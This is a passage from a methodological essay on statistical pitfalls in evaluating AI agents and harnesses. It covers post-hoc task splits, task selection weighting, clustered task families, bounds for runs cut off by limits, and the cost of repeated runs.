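They also plotted each problem's score under ZEBRA against its score under the baseline, and noted that harder problems tend to lie above the line of equal scores. This plot is weaker evidence. First, if the baseline was unlucky on a problem, the problem's point moves left, which makes it look harder, and also lands further above the line. Second, the plot shows whichever version of ZEBRA did better on each problem. If all three methods were equally good, picking the better of two 15-run averages would add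 as much as 7 points on a problem with a true average of 50%, but only about 3 on one with a true average of 95%. The plot would therefore show a larger "gain" on problems with middling scores.

Harder tasks also tend to face more budget pressure. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen handled this by setting each problem's budget as a fraction of its own average cost. When they cut the easy problems' budgets to 30% of average cost, one version of ZEBRA gained a small but significant lead, so tight budgets probably explain part of the apparent effect of difficulty. A context sweep could do the same by capping each task at, say, half of its usual peak context. Any remaining differences in sensitivity would then come from something other than how much context the tasks normally use.

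Task categories raise the same problem as difficulty scores if researchers choose them after seeing the results. *Harness or Model?* compared Anthropic's harness with a neutral one on 80 tasks, using Claude Opus 4.8. The harnesses' average scores differed by 1.25 points, but Anthropic's trailed by 9.0 points on the 61 repository tasks and led by 23.7 on the 19 programming-contest problems. When Arjmandi shuffled the category labels among the tasks, a contrast this large appeared in only 0.3% of shuffles.

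That would be strong evidence if the split had been the only one considered. The study's plan predicted that any advantage would depend on the type of task, but Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, and no record shows how many others were considered. It is also unclear how many tests to correct for. The adjusted p-value was 0.10 with seven tests and 0.013 after a reviewer asked for a shorter list of four. GPT-5.5 showed no such contrast between its two harnesses, though it solved every contest problem in both. Arjmandi presents the split as a pattern for a new study to test.

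*Bud ContextCompact 2.0* gives an example of such a test. In the first 60 tasks, outcomes differed between the two conditions in 14 pairs of long sessions, with 11 favoring one condition and 3 the other (*p* = 0.057). The developers then fixed the definition of a long session and the statistical test before running 40 new tasks. In those, the split was 10 to 6 in the same direction (*p* = 0.45). The second result is compatible with either a smaller effect or none, and without it the first would have looked more convincing than it was.

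As in Lewis's study, the selection of tasks can also make an effect look broader or narrower than it is. Arjmandi's pool of 80 came from 256 tasks that two agents had each attempted once. It included all 24 that only one agent had solved, plus 28 that both had solved and 28 that both had failed. Tasks that only one agent had solved therefore made up 30% of the pool but only 9% of the full set. An estimate for the full set would have to count each task that both agents solved 4.7 times (132/28) and each task that both failed 3.6 times (100/28).

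### Related tasks and runs that end early

Thirty tasks may contain far fewer than 30 independent pieces of evidence. If three of them are variants of one problem, a budget that cuts a crucial fact may break all three, and those failures would reflect a single weakness. The 3,024 pairs in Xu and colleagues come from 36 families of tasks, each built from one request and one set of facts. Each of 21 models attempted four pairs per family. To calculate a confidence interval, the researchers repeatedly drew whole families at random instead of individual pairs.

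The longer tool menu lowered success by 12.3 points on average, with an interval of 9.9 to 14.6 from resampling task families. Resampling models gave an interval three times as wide, from 5.7 to 19.8. Success fell in 34 of the 36 task families, but the loss was concentrated in certain models. The eight models that never hit the response cap changed by less than 3 points. A sweep with a single model would therefore have shown a widespread problem or almost none, depending on the model.

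Xu and colleagues also show a way to handle runs that a limit ends before the agent can finish. Counting these runs as failures confuses the agent's ability with the effect of the limit, and dropping them leaves an unrepresentative set of tasks. Instead, they calculated how much those runs could have changed the result. With the longer menu, 472 pairs went from success to failure and 101 from failure to success, a net loss of 371. The limit cut off 48 failed runs with the short menu and 411 with the long one.

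In the worst case for the long menu, all 48 cut-off short-menu runs would have succeeded and all 411 cut-off long-menu runs would have failed, for a net loss of 419 pairs, or 13.9 points. In the best case, the 411 would have succeeded and the 48 would have failed, for a net gain of 40 pairs, or 1.3 points. The width of this range shows how much the conclusion depends on the cut-off runs. The same calculation would work for context sweeps in which the harness stops a run once the window is full, if researchers publish the number of stopped runs at each budget.

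The log should also record which limit ended each run. The grader in this study labeled 849 failures as mistakes in choosing a tool. The agent had made no tool call in any of them, and in 838 the cap had cut off the response. A researcher who relied on the labels would have tried to improve the agent's choice of tools, when most of these runs needed room for a longer response.

### The cost of repeated runs

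Running each task 20 times is affordable for many benchmarks. The GPT-5.5 runs in *Harness or Model?* cost about $554 for 320 attempts at coding tasks, or $1.73 each. At that price, the two-stage procedure would cost about $800 and the full 1,200 runs about $2,100. Researchers already pay for experiments of this size. *When Agents Fail* (2026), a comparison of coding harnesses, scheduled 2,880 runs on 45 tasks, with four runs per task for each pairing of model and harness. One pairing solved 89% of the tasks at least once but only 71% on an average attempt, a gap that single runs would have hidden.

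Settling the question about the drug-discovery agent would take 80 runs, compared with 150 in the original sweep. COX1 would need 20 runs at each of two settings, the default and tight_chars, and DRD2 would need 20 each at the default and compact_counts. Sun and colleagues report an average of 44 minutes per target, so the 80 runs would take about 60 hours one after another, or about 200 if every run used all ten iterations. Running them in parallel would shorten the wait.

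Researchers can also test fewer budgets and use the saved runs to repeat each task. Running each task once at five budgets gives a rough curve of the average score, while running it several times at two budgets shows less of the curve but more about which tasks depend on the budget. If the goal is only to estimate the average, adding new tasks is usually better than repeating old ones.

The objection is much stronger for long tasks. In the machine-learning study with the 64,000-token limit, each run could last 24 hours, so 460 runs would take up to about 11,000 hours of machine time. Researchers who can do only a few runs can learn more from each one by recording partial progress and the number of steps, or by restarting from a compaction as Min and colleagues did. If even that takes too much machine time, they can still publish the result of every run and the bounds on flips, without claiming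 that only a few tasks are sensitive.
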